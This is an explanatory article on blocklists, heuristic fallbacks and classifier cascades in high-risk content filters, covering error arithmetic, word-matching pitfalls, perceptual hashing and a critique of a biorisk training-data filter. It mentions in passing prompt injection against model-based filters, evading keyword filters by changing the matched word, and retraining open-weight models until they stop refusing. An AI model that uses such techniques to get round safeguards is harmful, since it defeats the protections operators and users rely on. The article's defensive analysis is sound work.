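# Blocklists and Heuristic Fallbacks in High-Risk Content Filters

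## What a content filter consists of and how its errors are counted

A content filter is software that decides whether material may pass. Social networks filter posts and pictures, and chatbot companies filter what people type and the model's output. A filter is high-risk when a single item it misses can do serious harm. Such items include instructions for a weapon, images of child abuse, encouragement to self-harm, and threats that someone means to carry out.

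Such filters combine a learned classifier with hand-written rules. The classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score items for harmfulness. The rules range from lists of forbidden words to simple tests that take over when the classifier cannot produce a result. Engineers expect a classifier to have measured error rates before it is deployed, but word lists often go into use without them, even though a word list can block or release the same message.

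### The path of one message

A filtering pipeline is the sequence of checks an item passes through before a service allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a ready-made pipeline sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud company. When a user sends a chatbot a message, such as a question about how to make a poison, the service compares it with every policy the customer has switched on (forbidden words, forbidden topics, harmful content and so on), all at once to save time. If the message matches any policy, the user receives a prewritten refusal and the service discards the model's output. Otherwise the model answers, and the service checks the answer too. If the answer violates a policy, the service replaces it with the refusal or removes the sensitive details. If not, the user receives the answer unchanged.

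Detecting content and deciding what to do about it are separate steps. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system in which small detector programs run in parallel and return their findings, and a separate policy manager chooses the action. The same match can therefore have different results. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions, which are to block the text, mask it (for names, email addresses and similar information), or record the match without changing the text.

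Some items go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss or escalate them. The company bans users for serious violations and notifies the police when a threat to others looks imminent and credible. Human review can be slow. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited a year of labels on the social network Bluesky. Software typically labeled pornography within seconds of posting, while moderators, who label threats by hand, took a median of almost eleven days.

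### Blocklists, heuristic rules and learned classifiers

A blocklist is a list of words, patterns or fingerprints of known items. When an item matches, the pipeline blocks it or sends it for further checks. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud service write lists of up to 10,000 terms, each an exact string or a pattern that covers many strings. For child abuse material, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) names both blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and Safer, a learned classifier from the non-profit Thorn.

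A heuristic rule is a hand-written test, such as a word count or a pattern match, used in place of a judgment about meaning. For example, a rule might allow any message of fewer than four words.

The part of the pipeline that looks learned also contains hand-written rules. A classifier returns a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the pipeline acts. Bluesky sends pictures to a commercial classifier, Hive, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual concepts. Bluesky's own program, Automod, turns those scores into labels by fixed rules. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces a self-harm label. Automod ignores many of the other scores. Singh and colleagues ran the published version of Automod, which reproduced 311 of 336 real Bluesky labels, and then studied 36 unsafe posts that the system had missed. In 22 of them, Hive had given a raised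 score that fell short of Automod's threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were all for concepts that no rule used. Different rules might have caught many of the 36 posts, with some additional false alarms, but an outsider would have attributed all the misses to the classifier.

### Three jobs for a rule

A hard rule blocks an item regardless of the classifier's score. In a sample response that Microsoft publishes for developers, the classifier rates a text "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but the service cuts the text off because it matched a term on the customer's blocklist.

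A rule can also run before the classifier in a cascade, where a check that needs little compute settles some items and passes the rest to one that needs more. Items cleared by the first check never reach the classifier, so even a good classifier cannot correct a miss at that stage.

A rule can also be a fallback, a different and usually simpler method used when the main classifier fails, times out or gives an uncertain result. The pipeline is in fallback mode while this method is making the decisions. The fallback can only take over from a failed classifier if the pipeline detects the failure. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) reports a silent failure in a project to sort patients' written complaints in Kinyarwanda by urgency. A copy of the model loaded without error even though it lacked its tokenizer, the part that turns text into units the model can process. It then returned well-formed probabilities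 for text it could not read, and these amounted to a default guess about how common each level of urgency is. Instead of using a fallback, a pipeline can fail open (let the item through) or fail closed (block it). The filter in *PolicyGuard* (2026), which stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, fails closed if its classifier has not returned a result within ten seconds.

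The same word list could do all three jobs, but its errors would matter differently in each. As a hard rule, it causes harm through false alarms. In a cascade that releases whatever does not match, the concern is misses. As a fallback, it makes both kinds of error, and there is no later check to correct them.

### Deterministic or learned, validated or not

How a component works is separate from what is known about its errors. People confuse the two when they assume that a rule is crude and a model is tested, or, about as often, that a rule is safe because it is predictable. Here, a deterministic component is one whose verdict a person can work out from the written rule, while a learned component takes its behaviour from examples. Validating a component means measuring its errors, before relying on it, on items that represent its actual use. Both deterministic and learned components can be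 validated or unvalidated, and all four combinations exist in practice.

Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, including English. These learned components have therefore been validated for English, at least by Microsoft. They may score a Swahili message just as readily, but Microsoft warns that quality can vary outside the eight languages and tells customers to do their own testing. Until customers do, the classifiers are unvalidated for Swahili.

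A customer's new blocklist is deterministic and unvalidated. Microsoft advises waiting about five minutes for a new term to take effect and then testing the list. That test confirms that the filter matches the term, but it doesn't measure how many harmless messages contain it. Validating the list takes labour but no new technology. The customer runs it in a record-only mode like the one AWS offers, draws a random sample of both matched and unmatched traffic, and has people label it.

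Validation results can also become outdated. AWS recommends that customers keep testing its filters because it updates the underlying models automatically, and an error rate measured in March may not apply to a later model. A word list changes only when someone edits it, but its results can also become outdated as language changes.

A test that counts only missed cases can pass a model that raises many false alarms. Bayizere at one point accepted or rejected models based only on the share of critical cases they caught. One configuration passed by marking as critical almost every case that was urgent but not critical.

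### Counting the errors

Describing a filter's errors mainly requires four quantities. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches; the rest are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, which depends on the traffic and not on the filter.

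Suppose a service carries 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 900 of the harmful messages and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged messages are harmful, so precision is about 8%, with about eleven false alarms for every catch. If each flag takes a minute to review, a day's flags would keep 23 reviewers busy for an eight-hour shift.

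The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The filter in the example would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.09% for half of its flags to be right, assuming it still caught the same harmful content. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here because the filter scores 99.0%, while a filter that never flags anything scores 99.9%.

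Real base rates are often this low or lower. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compares detecting them to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table applies the example filter's recall and false-positive rate to traffic with different base rates. The precisions are calculated from these rates and do not describe any company's filter.

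| Traffic | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A test set that is half harmful | 50% | 99% |
| Harmful posts in a random Bluesky sample (Singh and colleagues) | 2.7% | 71% |
| Hateful tweets (Tonneau and colleagues) | 0.29% | 21% |
| The example | 0.1% | 8% |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts (OpenAI) | 0.05% | 4% |
| Violent hateful tweets (Tonneau and colleagues) | 0.025% | 2% |

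A vendor can accurately report 99% precision on a balanced test set even if eleven out of twelve of the filter's flags are wrong in use, where harmful content is much rarer.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but usually increases the other. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall for hate speech in any of the eight languages they studied. However, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. The scores are therefore useful for ordering the queue for human reviewers, but they are a poor basis for removing posts automatically.

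Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers only have to check the items the filter flagged. Measuring recall also requires checking what it released. Singh and colleagues checked both kinds of post on Bluesky. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of 1,000 labelled posts, drawn in nearly equal numbers from nine labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22%. With only 27 cases, the true figure could plausibly be 10% or 40%. If they had studied only the labelled posts, they would not have seen the misses. This error is called verification bias.

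A classifier's error rates also differ from those of the whole pipeline, and they are little help in deciding where to place the classifier. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Microsoft's filter on 1,250 English prompts with an artificially high share of harmful ones. The filter flagged only 16 of the 46 harmful answers that the chatbots produced, a recall of about 35%. But the chatbots had already declined or safely handled most of the harmful requests, so harmful answers reached the user in 3.68% of exchanges with no filter and in 2.40% when the filter checked answers. Checking inputs instead lowered that to 1.28%, but only 48% of exchanges then ended in a safe and relevant answer, compared with 86% when the filter checked answers.

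### What high risk changes

Some misses are irreversible. *PolicyGuard* argues for failing closed because leaked data can't be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer. The argument is stronger for a bomb recipe, and it can justify poor precision. Eleven false alarms per catch may be acceptable if a person reviews each flag before anything drastic happens, but far too many if every flag goes straight to the police.

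Misses also tend to stay hidden. People whom a filter blocks by mistake know it and can complain, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* gives them an address for appeals. A person who obtains instructions for a weapon has no reason to report it, and nobody else sees the exchange in a private chat. Misses in public posts are only somewhat easier to find. Moderators on Bluesky mostly see posts that users report or software flags. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts in the random sample that fell under hand-applied labels. An operator who tunes a filter based on complaints therefore hears mainly about false alarms and will tend to loosen the filter.

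Misses are hard to find. In the example, 100 harmful messages lie among some 989,000 that the filter released. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would find no harmful messages nine times out of ten. Sometimes reviewers are not allowed to read the messages at all. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs through their pipeline, privacy and legal rules barred anyone from reading the content. An automatic grader assigned the harm labels, and nobody had checked it against human judgment on that traffic.

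## How a blocklist reaches a verdict, and why operators like it

A blocklist of words usually reaches its verdict in five steps. The program normalises the text, splits it into words, looks up each word, adds up the hits and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a list contains the word "bomb" and one hit is enough to block a message. A user writes "That film was a BOMB!" The program lowercases the text, removes the exclamation mark, splits the sentence into five words, finds "bomb", counts one hit and blocks the message. Every step worked as designed, but the verdict is wrong because the user was complaining about a film.

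### What each matching choice costs

Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitals and punctuation. In *Denied words*, the help page for one chatbot builder's filter, the entry "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". Normalisation can also remove differences that do matter. In an example from Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner*, the guide to a tool that screens prompts, the tool checks for a list of financial companies and ignores capitals. The entry for a company called Acorns therefore also matches the word "acorns" in a question about oak trees.

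Some programs search for the listed letters anywhere in the text without splitting it into words, which is called substring matching. Its best-known failure is the Scunthorpe problem, named after an English town whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. Protect AI's sample list uses this mode, so the entry "Citi" would flag any message containing the word "cities".

Whole-word matching avoids such accidents by requiring a word boundary on both sides of the match, but it misses other forms of the word. With the entry "cat", the workflow automation tool ByteChef skips "caterpillar" and "category", but it also skips "cats". On the chat service Discord, where communities write their own filters, moderators can add an asterisk before or after an entry to allow other letters there. The table uses mostly Discord's own examples to show the results for an operator who wants to flag every mention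 of a cat.

| Entry | Also finds | Flags by mistake | Still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | – | – | cats, bobcat |
| `cat*` | cats | catching, caterpillar | bobcat |
| `*cat` | bobcat | copycat | cats |
| `*cat*` | cats, bobcat | all of the above, plus scathing and locate | – |

Operators can exempt innocent words with an allow list, but they have to think of each word first. Discord caps the allow list of a custom keyword rule at 100 entries, according to its developer guide, *Auto Moderation*. Other tools mix the two methods. LiteLLM, software that passes an application's requests to language models, matches single words at word boundaries but phrases as substrings. A list with the phrase "kill me" would therefore block a video game player's question about how to open the skill menu.

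Listing every form of a word avoids these false matches but makes the list much longer in languages with many endings. *LDNOOBW V2*, a public collection of offensive-word lists, has 341 entries for Norwegian and 12,639 for Polish, with a note that the Polish list includes grammatical variations. Grammar may not explain the whole gap, since some compilers are more thorough than others. The Polish list would exceed the 10,000-item limit of the word filter described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*.

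In some languages, it is hard to tell where a word ends. Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, includes default rules for finding words, but according to the standard, no uniform set of rules resolves every issue across languages. Thai, Japanese and Chinese are written without spaces between words, as Microsoft's *Text boundaries* explains, while Vietnamese has spaces between syllables. Discord defines a whole-word match as one with whitespace on both sides. Taken literally, that rule would almost never find a listed word inside a Chinese sentence.

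A contributor to the forum thread *Censored pattern* recommends searching Chinese, Japanese and Korean text character by character instead. This is also substring matching and has the same drawback. The characters for Kyoto (京都) appear in the official name of Tokyo (東京都), so a filter looking for Kyoto would also flag Tokyo. A program can avoid this by first using a dictionary to split the text into words, but then mistakes in the dictionary can also cause mistakes in the filter.

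### One hit or two

After the program finds matches, it needs a rule for how many are enough to act on. OpenGuard's *Keyword Filter* lets the operator choose between acting on any listed keyword and acting only when all of them appear. Suppose a list has two words, and each appears in 60% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones, independently of the other. As in the earlier example, suppose 1,000 of the 1,000,000 messages sent each day are harmful.

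| Rule | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word | 840 | 160 | about 39,600 | 2% |
| Both words | 360 | 640 | about 400 | 47% |

The second rule would spare reviewers about 39,000 false alarms a day, but it would let through four times as many harmful messages. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because related words tend to occur together in harmless text too, as "knife" and "blood" do in a surgeon's notes. Requiring a fixed number of hits also ignores the length of the text, so the rule can flag a crime novel, which collects many hits, and miss a threat that is only four words long.

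Some filters weight matches by severity. LiteLLM gives each keyword a severity, and by default it blocks medium- and high-severity matches and ignores low-severity ones. Someone has to assign these severities by hand, and a wrong severity causes errors just as a wrong blocklist entry does.

Long lists also accumulate false alarms that are hard to notice when each entry is tested alone. If each of 10,000 entries matches one harmless message in a million, and the matches don't overlap, the whole list flags 1% of harmless messages, as many as the example filter does. An operator who tested each new entry on a few thousand messages would almost never see a false alarm.

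### Lists of known items

A blocklist can hold exact hashes of files instead of words. An exact hash is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern method different files practically never do, so false matches are negligible. But if someone changes one pixel of an image or saves it in another format, the new file has a different hash and the filter misses it.

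A perceptual hash describes roughly how a picture looks, so that similar pictures get similar hashes. PDQ, a method that Facebook published, works as follows:

1. The program shrinks the picture, converts it to shades of grey and smooths it down to a grid of 64 by 64 points.
2. A mathematical operation called a discrete cosine transform summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 numbers.
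3. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and each number below it becomes a 0, which gives a hash of 256 bits.

To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their hashes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. It is 0 for identical pictures and averages about 128 for unrelated ones. PDQ's specification recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match.

The threshold determines how much a copy can be altered and still match. Suppose four altered copies of a banned picture lie at distances of 6 (recompressed), 14 (resized), 28 (with a logo added) and 70 (cropped) from the original. An innocent picture with a similar layout lies at 60. A threshold of 31 catches three copies and misses the cropped one. A threshold of 75 catches all four but also flags the innocent picture. No threshold gets all five right, because the innocent picture is closer to the original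 than the cropped copy is.

Cropping also causes problems for real systems such as PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash for finding known images of child abuse. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) reports that PhotoDNA withstands common processing such as lossy compression but performs poorly on cropped images.

Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview by the British communications regulator, describes both false positives and false negatives as non-negligible. If the bits of a PDQ hash were random and independent, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ by 31 bits or fewer about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. But real pictures often share features, as two portraits against a plain wall do, so false matches can be more frequent than that estimate.

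Even a tiny error rate adds up, because the filter compares every upload with every entry. A service that checks 10 million pictures a day against 1 million hashes makes 10 trillion comparisons. At one false match per trillion comparisons, it would get ten false matches a day. If a looser threshold raised the rate to one per billion, it would get 10,000.

### The operating benefits

Operators use blocklists mostly for practical reasons, including speed. Matching is fast because the program only compares characters. It can combine the whole list into one search structure and read the text once, however many entries there are, whereas a neural network does millions of multiplications for each message. *Performance Benchmarks*, from SafeLLM, a small project that makes such filters, reports less than 0.01 milliseconds for a keyword scan on an ordinary processor and 20 to 25 milliseconds for a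 model that looks for personal data. The difference matters to a social network that checks every post, though someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice it.

Because blocklists need less computing, they also cost less to run. On its European price list, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, AWS charges nothing for word filters and pattern filters, but about €0.26 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters each for learned content filters. At that rate, screening a million short messages a day would cost roughly €94,000 a year. This comparison leaves out reviewers' wages, which can exceed that amount when a free filter raises many false alarms.

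A blocklist can run on the machine that already holds the text, without a graphics processor or a network call. It therefore keeps working when another company's server is down, and the text stays private. The program described in tdspora's *Safety Guardrails* accepts rules that users write in plain language and checks them for attempts to manipulate the language model behind it. By default, it uses a local pattern matcher, which downloads no model and sends nothing over the network. Customers can switch to a learned classifier, but they have to install one or connect their own. The guide gives no error rate for the pattern matcher.

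A match also shows why content was blocked. LiteLLM's error message names the keyword or pattern that caused the block, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service returns the matching entry. A moderator who receives a complaint can see the reason at once, but the same message shows someone trying to evade the filter which word to change. For that reason, tdspora withholds the matched category from the user and keeps it in an internal record that operators can read.

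Operators can change a list within minutes because a new entry requires no labelled examples or retraining. This matters most during an attack. Discord advises moderators facing a raid (a coordinated flood of unwanted messages) to add the phrases that attackers are repeating. The products' limits on list length are generous for English but would constrain a list that needs every ending of every word.

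| Product | Maximum number of entries | Maximum length of an entry | Delay before a change works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters | usually 5 minutes at most |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | 10,000 per list | 1,000 characters | about 5 minutes |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | 10,000 | three words | not given |
| Discord, custom keyword filters | 1,000 in each of three filters | 60 characters | real time |

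Finally, staff without machine-learning skills can maintain a list. AWS customers upload a text file or type entries into a web page, and on Discord, community moderators maintain the lists. But easy editing also lets small mistakes go straight into use. In Protect AI's sample list, a missing comma joins "Chase" and "M1 Finance" into a single entry, so neither name on its own triggers the filter. If a LiteLLM customer stores a list file in a place the program doesn't accept, the program skips the file and runs that category with no rules. The start-up log records the problem, but to users the filter looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

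### Does determinism make a rule safe?

Operators also value lists because they give the same verdict every time, and some treat this consistency as a form of safety. Temporal, a company whose software runs multi-step jobs, makes this argument in its recipe *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. A language model first classifies a text as safe, for review, or to be blocked. Hard rules then look for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords, and any match changes the verdict to "block". In the recipe's example, the model rates a product review safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address for readers to write to.

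Temporal's reason is that language models can make things up, and that users can manipulate them with instructions hidden in the text. This is a good argument for having a rule, because wording elsewhere in a message can't stop a pattern matcher from finding an email address.

Determinism is a weaker argument for trusting any particular rule. A rule can only turn other verdicts into blocks, so adding one can never lower the pipeline's recall or its false-positive rate. Suppose an operator adds a rule to the example filter that catches 30 of the 100 harmful messages the filter missed, but wrongly flags another 0.5% of the harmless ones. That adds 4,995 false alarms, or about 167 for each extra catch. Another equally deterministic rule might add the same 30 catches with only ten false alarms.

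The recipe makes this easier to measure because it stores the model's verdict and reasoning alongside each override. People could label a sample of these disagreements to find out how often the rule was right. Microsoft offers a setting that stops the analysis at the first blocklist match, without running the model. This saves computing but leaves no model verdict to compare with the rule's. Neither approach reveals the harmful messages that both the rule and the model missed.

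Repeatable verdicts help with debugging and audits. An engineer can rerun a message that someone complained about, get the same result, correct the blocklist entry and confirm the fix. An auditor can reconstruct a decision from last year if the operator kept the old version of the list. The operator may not have that version if a vendor maintains the list. AWS, for example, continually updates its list of profanities.

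Verdicts can also stop being repeatable when a rule depends on a model. To filter pictures, LiteLLM has a vision model describe each one and then searches the description for keywords. If the model calls the same kitchen knife a "weapon" one day and a "utensil" the next, the verdict may change even though nobody has edited the list.

The main advantage of a blocklist is that a person can read it and predict the verdict. Repeatability is not unique to rules, since an ordinary classifier with fixed weights also gives the same text essentially the same score each time, unlike a language model that varies its wording.

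None of this shows how often the verdict is right. The filter in the opening example blocks the disappointed filmgoer every time, and the list with the missing comma lets "Chase" through every time. A program that released every message would also be deterministic. Consistency can concentrate the harm, because the same people meet the same error repeatedly. For example, a substring filter that blocks "Scunthorpe" will reject a resident's form each time they submit it.

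### When a list is the right instrument

A blocklist works well when it targets a known item rather than a meaning. One of LiteLLM's sample patterns matches the letters AKIA followed by 16 capitals or digits, which is the format of an AWS access key. A string like that is almost certainly a key, whatever the rest of the sentence is about. The same holds for the address of a banned website, an unusual project codename or the hash of a picture that investigators have already identified. In these cases a match is almost always a violation, so the filter doesn't need to interpret the content.

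A blocklist can still miss altered copies and items that nobody has listed, so the value of a hash list depends on whether someone is collecting known pictures. According to Ofcom, platforms can use shared databases for child abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images published without consent, but none yet exists for fraudulent advertisements or pictures that promote illegal drugs. Platforms also have to trust whoever compiles the database, because an innocent picture added by mistake would produce a perfect match.

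A name can look like a known item, but many people can share it, as users discovered when ChatGPT refused to write certain names. Slurs are closer to known items, and Discord considers racial slurs unacceptable in almost all communities regardless of context, but it suggests exempting a channel where members discuss such language seriously. For words that often have an innocent use, it recommends alerting a moderator instead of blocking the message.

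Whether a message about self-harm, threats or weapons is dangerous depends mostly on its meaning. "I can't go on" may come from a marathon runner or from someone in danger, and a list of chemical names can't distinguish a student from a poisoner. LiteLLM's developers recommend its filter for cases that don't require a machine-learning model, yet they also supply ready-made keyword categories for self-harm, violence and illegal weapons. For discrimination, which also depends on context, they warn of false positives on legitimate discussions and suggest adding a learned filter when the stakes are high. That advice fits self-harm and weapons at least as well. In those categories, a keyword match is a reason to examine a message more closely, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that the message is harmless.

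## Blocklists placed in front of a learned classifier

If a keyword match is a reason to look more closely, an obvious design is a cascade in which the classifier reads only text that matches the blocklist and the pipeline releases the rest. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* describes safety checks for language models that follow the same principle and run in order of increasing capability and cost.

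The classifier can use context, which the blocklist does not consider. As Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a reader can tell only from context whether "virus" belongs to virology or to computer security.

### The arithmetic of two checks

A cascade catches a harmful item only if both checks flag it:

cascade recall = list's recall × classifier's recall on the harmful items that the list matched

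When a blocklist decides which messages reach a classifier, the recall of the whole cascade cannot exceed the list's recall. The service in the earlier example receives 1,000,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the operator puts a list in front of the classifier that matches 80% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones, the list passes on 800 harmful messages. Assuming for now that the classifier does equally well on harmful messages with and without listed words, it catches 90% of these, or 720. A perfect classifier would catch all 800, but the other 200 would still get through, because the pipeline releases them without running the classifier.

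False-positive rates multiply in the same way, so the cascade also has the advantage of flagging fewer harmless messages than the classifier would alone. The classifier's false-positive rate on harmless messages that match the blocklist is usually higher than its overall rate, because a surgeon's note about knives looks more like a threat than a shopping list does. If 5% of harmless messages match and the classifier flags 10% of those, the cascade flags 0.5% of harmless messages, half as many as the classifier alone.

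The operator could instead let either check block a message. A harmful message then gets through only if both checks miss it:

share missed = share the list misses × share of those that the classifier also misses

false-positive rate = list's rate + classifier's rate − share of harmless items that both flag

With the same numbers, the pipeline misses 20% × 10% = 2% of harmful messages and flags 5% + 1% − 0.5% = 5.5% of harmless ones.

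| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Messages the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 800 | 200 | 49,950 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade (both must flag) | 720 | 280 | 4,995 | 50,750 |
| Either may block | 980 | 20 | 54,945 | 949,250 |

The cascade cuts the classifier's work by about 95% but nearly triples the misses. The last arrangement cuts the misses to 20, but most of its false alarms come from the list. The list therefore needs to be broad in a cascade and narrow when it can block content on its own.

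The figure of 980 is probably too high, because messages that avoid the usual vocabulary may be hard for the classifier as well. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages that match the list and only 70% of those that don't, which keeps its overall recall at 90%. The cascade then catches 760 instead of 720, while the either-may-block pipeline catches 940 instead of 980. An operator can't calculate either figure from the overall recall of each check, and has to measure the classifier's recall separately on matched and unmatched messages.

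The ceiling also depends on how many hits are needed for escalation. For the earlier two-word list, the ceiling is 84% if either word is enough and 36% if the rule requires both.

### A cascade for training data

One of the best-documented cascades screens a language model's training data instead of users' messages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models that know little about biological weapons. They were concerned about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and no company filters the conversation. A model that never learned the material should be harder to misuse.

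The team targeted "proxy knowledge" rather than truly dangerous text. This proxy was the virology and laboratory technique tested by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam. The exam's makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers containing such knowledge and a larger collection of general biology papers.

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from 15,231 of the proxy papers:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read each paper and extracted scientific terms that would be rare in ordinary text.
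2. The same model then looked at each term by itself and kept those relevant to biological risk.
3. The team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, as opposed to general biology papers. It chose the 40% figure by trying several values on a separate set of documents.

This left 6,178 terms. A published sample includes "filoviruses" (the family that contains Ebola) but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". The exclusivity rule allows terms like the last two because up to 60% of a term's occurrences can be in ordinary biology. It also compares proxy papers only with other biology papers, so it doesn't measure how often a term appears in news reports or software forums.

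The pipeline escalated every document that contained two or more blocklist terms. These made up 8.42% of the 410 million documents for pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the documents for annealing (a shorter final stage on better material). All other documents went into the training data with no further check.

The second check was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It read long documents in chunks and rejected any with a chunk that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team picked this low threshold because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the cascade would have removed 2%.

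Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. About half of that went to generating synthetic text, while running the classifier on the matched documents used only about 0.25% of training compute. If matched documents are of average length, running the classifier on every document would have raised the filter's total to roughly 3.5%. The blocklist therefore saved less than 3% of training compute, a modest saving given that it limits the filter's recall. The saving in processor time was probably larger, because the filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, nearly a fifth of the processor time needed to train one of the models.

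### What the list's test could not show

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on documents that had not contributed any terms to it. The first test set contained scientific papers, other reference documents, and versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The list matched 98.0% of the proxy documents (recall), and 58.3% of the documents it matched were proxy documents (precision). When the team added 7,664 web documents for a second test, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%. They write that these results suggest the filter is probably removing the vast majority of proxy documents.

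The test can't support that conclusion for web text. According to the paper's appendix, the added documents came from a set of about 75,000 web documents that Llama labelled as proxy or not. The blocklist had already escalated every document in that set, so the test included no web documents that the list had missed.

The published figures confirm this. If the list matched all the added documents, both the 1,027 that Llama labelled as proxy and the 6,637 that it did not, adding those counts to the first test's results gives a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%, exactly the figures in the paper.

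| Added web documents | Proxy | Not proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by the list | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Not matched by the list | none in the test | none in the test |

This is verification bias. The test can estimate precision, which compares the two cells in the top row. It can't estimate recall, which compares the two cells in the "proxy" column, because one of them is empty. The list scores 100% recall on these documents whatever it misses elsewhere, so measured recall rose slightly when the harder material was added. The same happens in medicine when doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scan looks suspicious. Every cancer the biopsies confirm is one the scan found, so the scan appears to miss nothing.

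The blocklist could have missed many proxy documents. About 11% of the web documents that Llama labelled were proxy documents. If the same share applies to all 34.5 million matched pretraining documents, the list matched about 3.9 million proxy documents. It left some 375 million documents unmatched, and its recall depends on how many of those contain proxy knowledge.

| Share of unmatched documents with proxy knowledge | Documents missed | Recall on the web |
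|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

These shares are hypothetical, but the added web documents would have given the same test result under any of them. Labelling a random sample of unmatched documents would have started to narrow the range of possible shares.

The list may do worse on the web than on papers. Llama was instructed to look for terms that rarely occur outside scientific literature, so a magazine article that explains the same method in plain words may not contain two of them. The rewritten papers should have tested for this, since the team made them to represent other kinds of writing. But for the articles and lectures, the team instructed the model to keep all technical terminology, which preserved the words the list searches for.

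Llama chose the blocklist terms and also decided which web documents were proxy documents, so a topic it failed to identify as risky could be missing from both the blocklist and the proxy documents. O'Brien and colleagues published no error rates for ModernBERT, so even for scientific papers, a reader can't calculate the recall of the complete cascade and can conclude only that it is at most 98%.

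The paper acknowledges that the team did not measure the filters' performance on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard, and that the filters probably have high false-positive rates. It is misleading to quote the 98% figure without this context as the share of dangerous web pages that a blocklist finds.

Another training-data project had a similar weakness. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist without a classifier to remove discussion of AI systems, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. They checked its recall on 529 documents they had labelled themselves. However, they had designed the list to catch 230 of these documents, and they had found many of the test documents by searching for keywords, which makes those documents easy for a keyword filter to catch.

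### What the trained models knew

The trained models provide evidence of the list's recall that doesn't depend on which documents anyone labelled. If the filter had let through a large amount of relevant text, the models should have learned from it. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered data and gave them two versions of the exam. In the first, the prompt listed all four answers and the model chose one. In the second, the model scored each answer without the others in the prompt. The researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Guessing would give 25% on either version.

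| Filter | Annealing documents removed | Exam, choosing among four answers | Exam, scoring each answer alone | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, then classifier | 5.0% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
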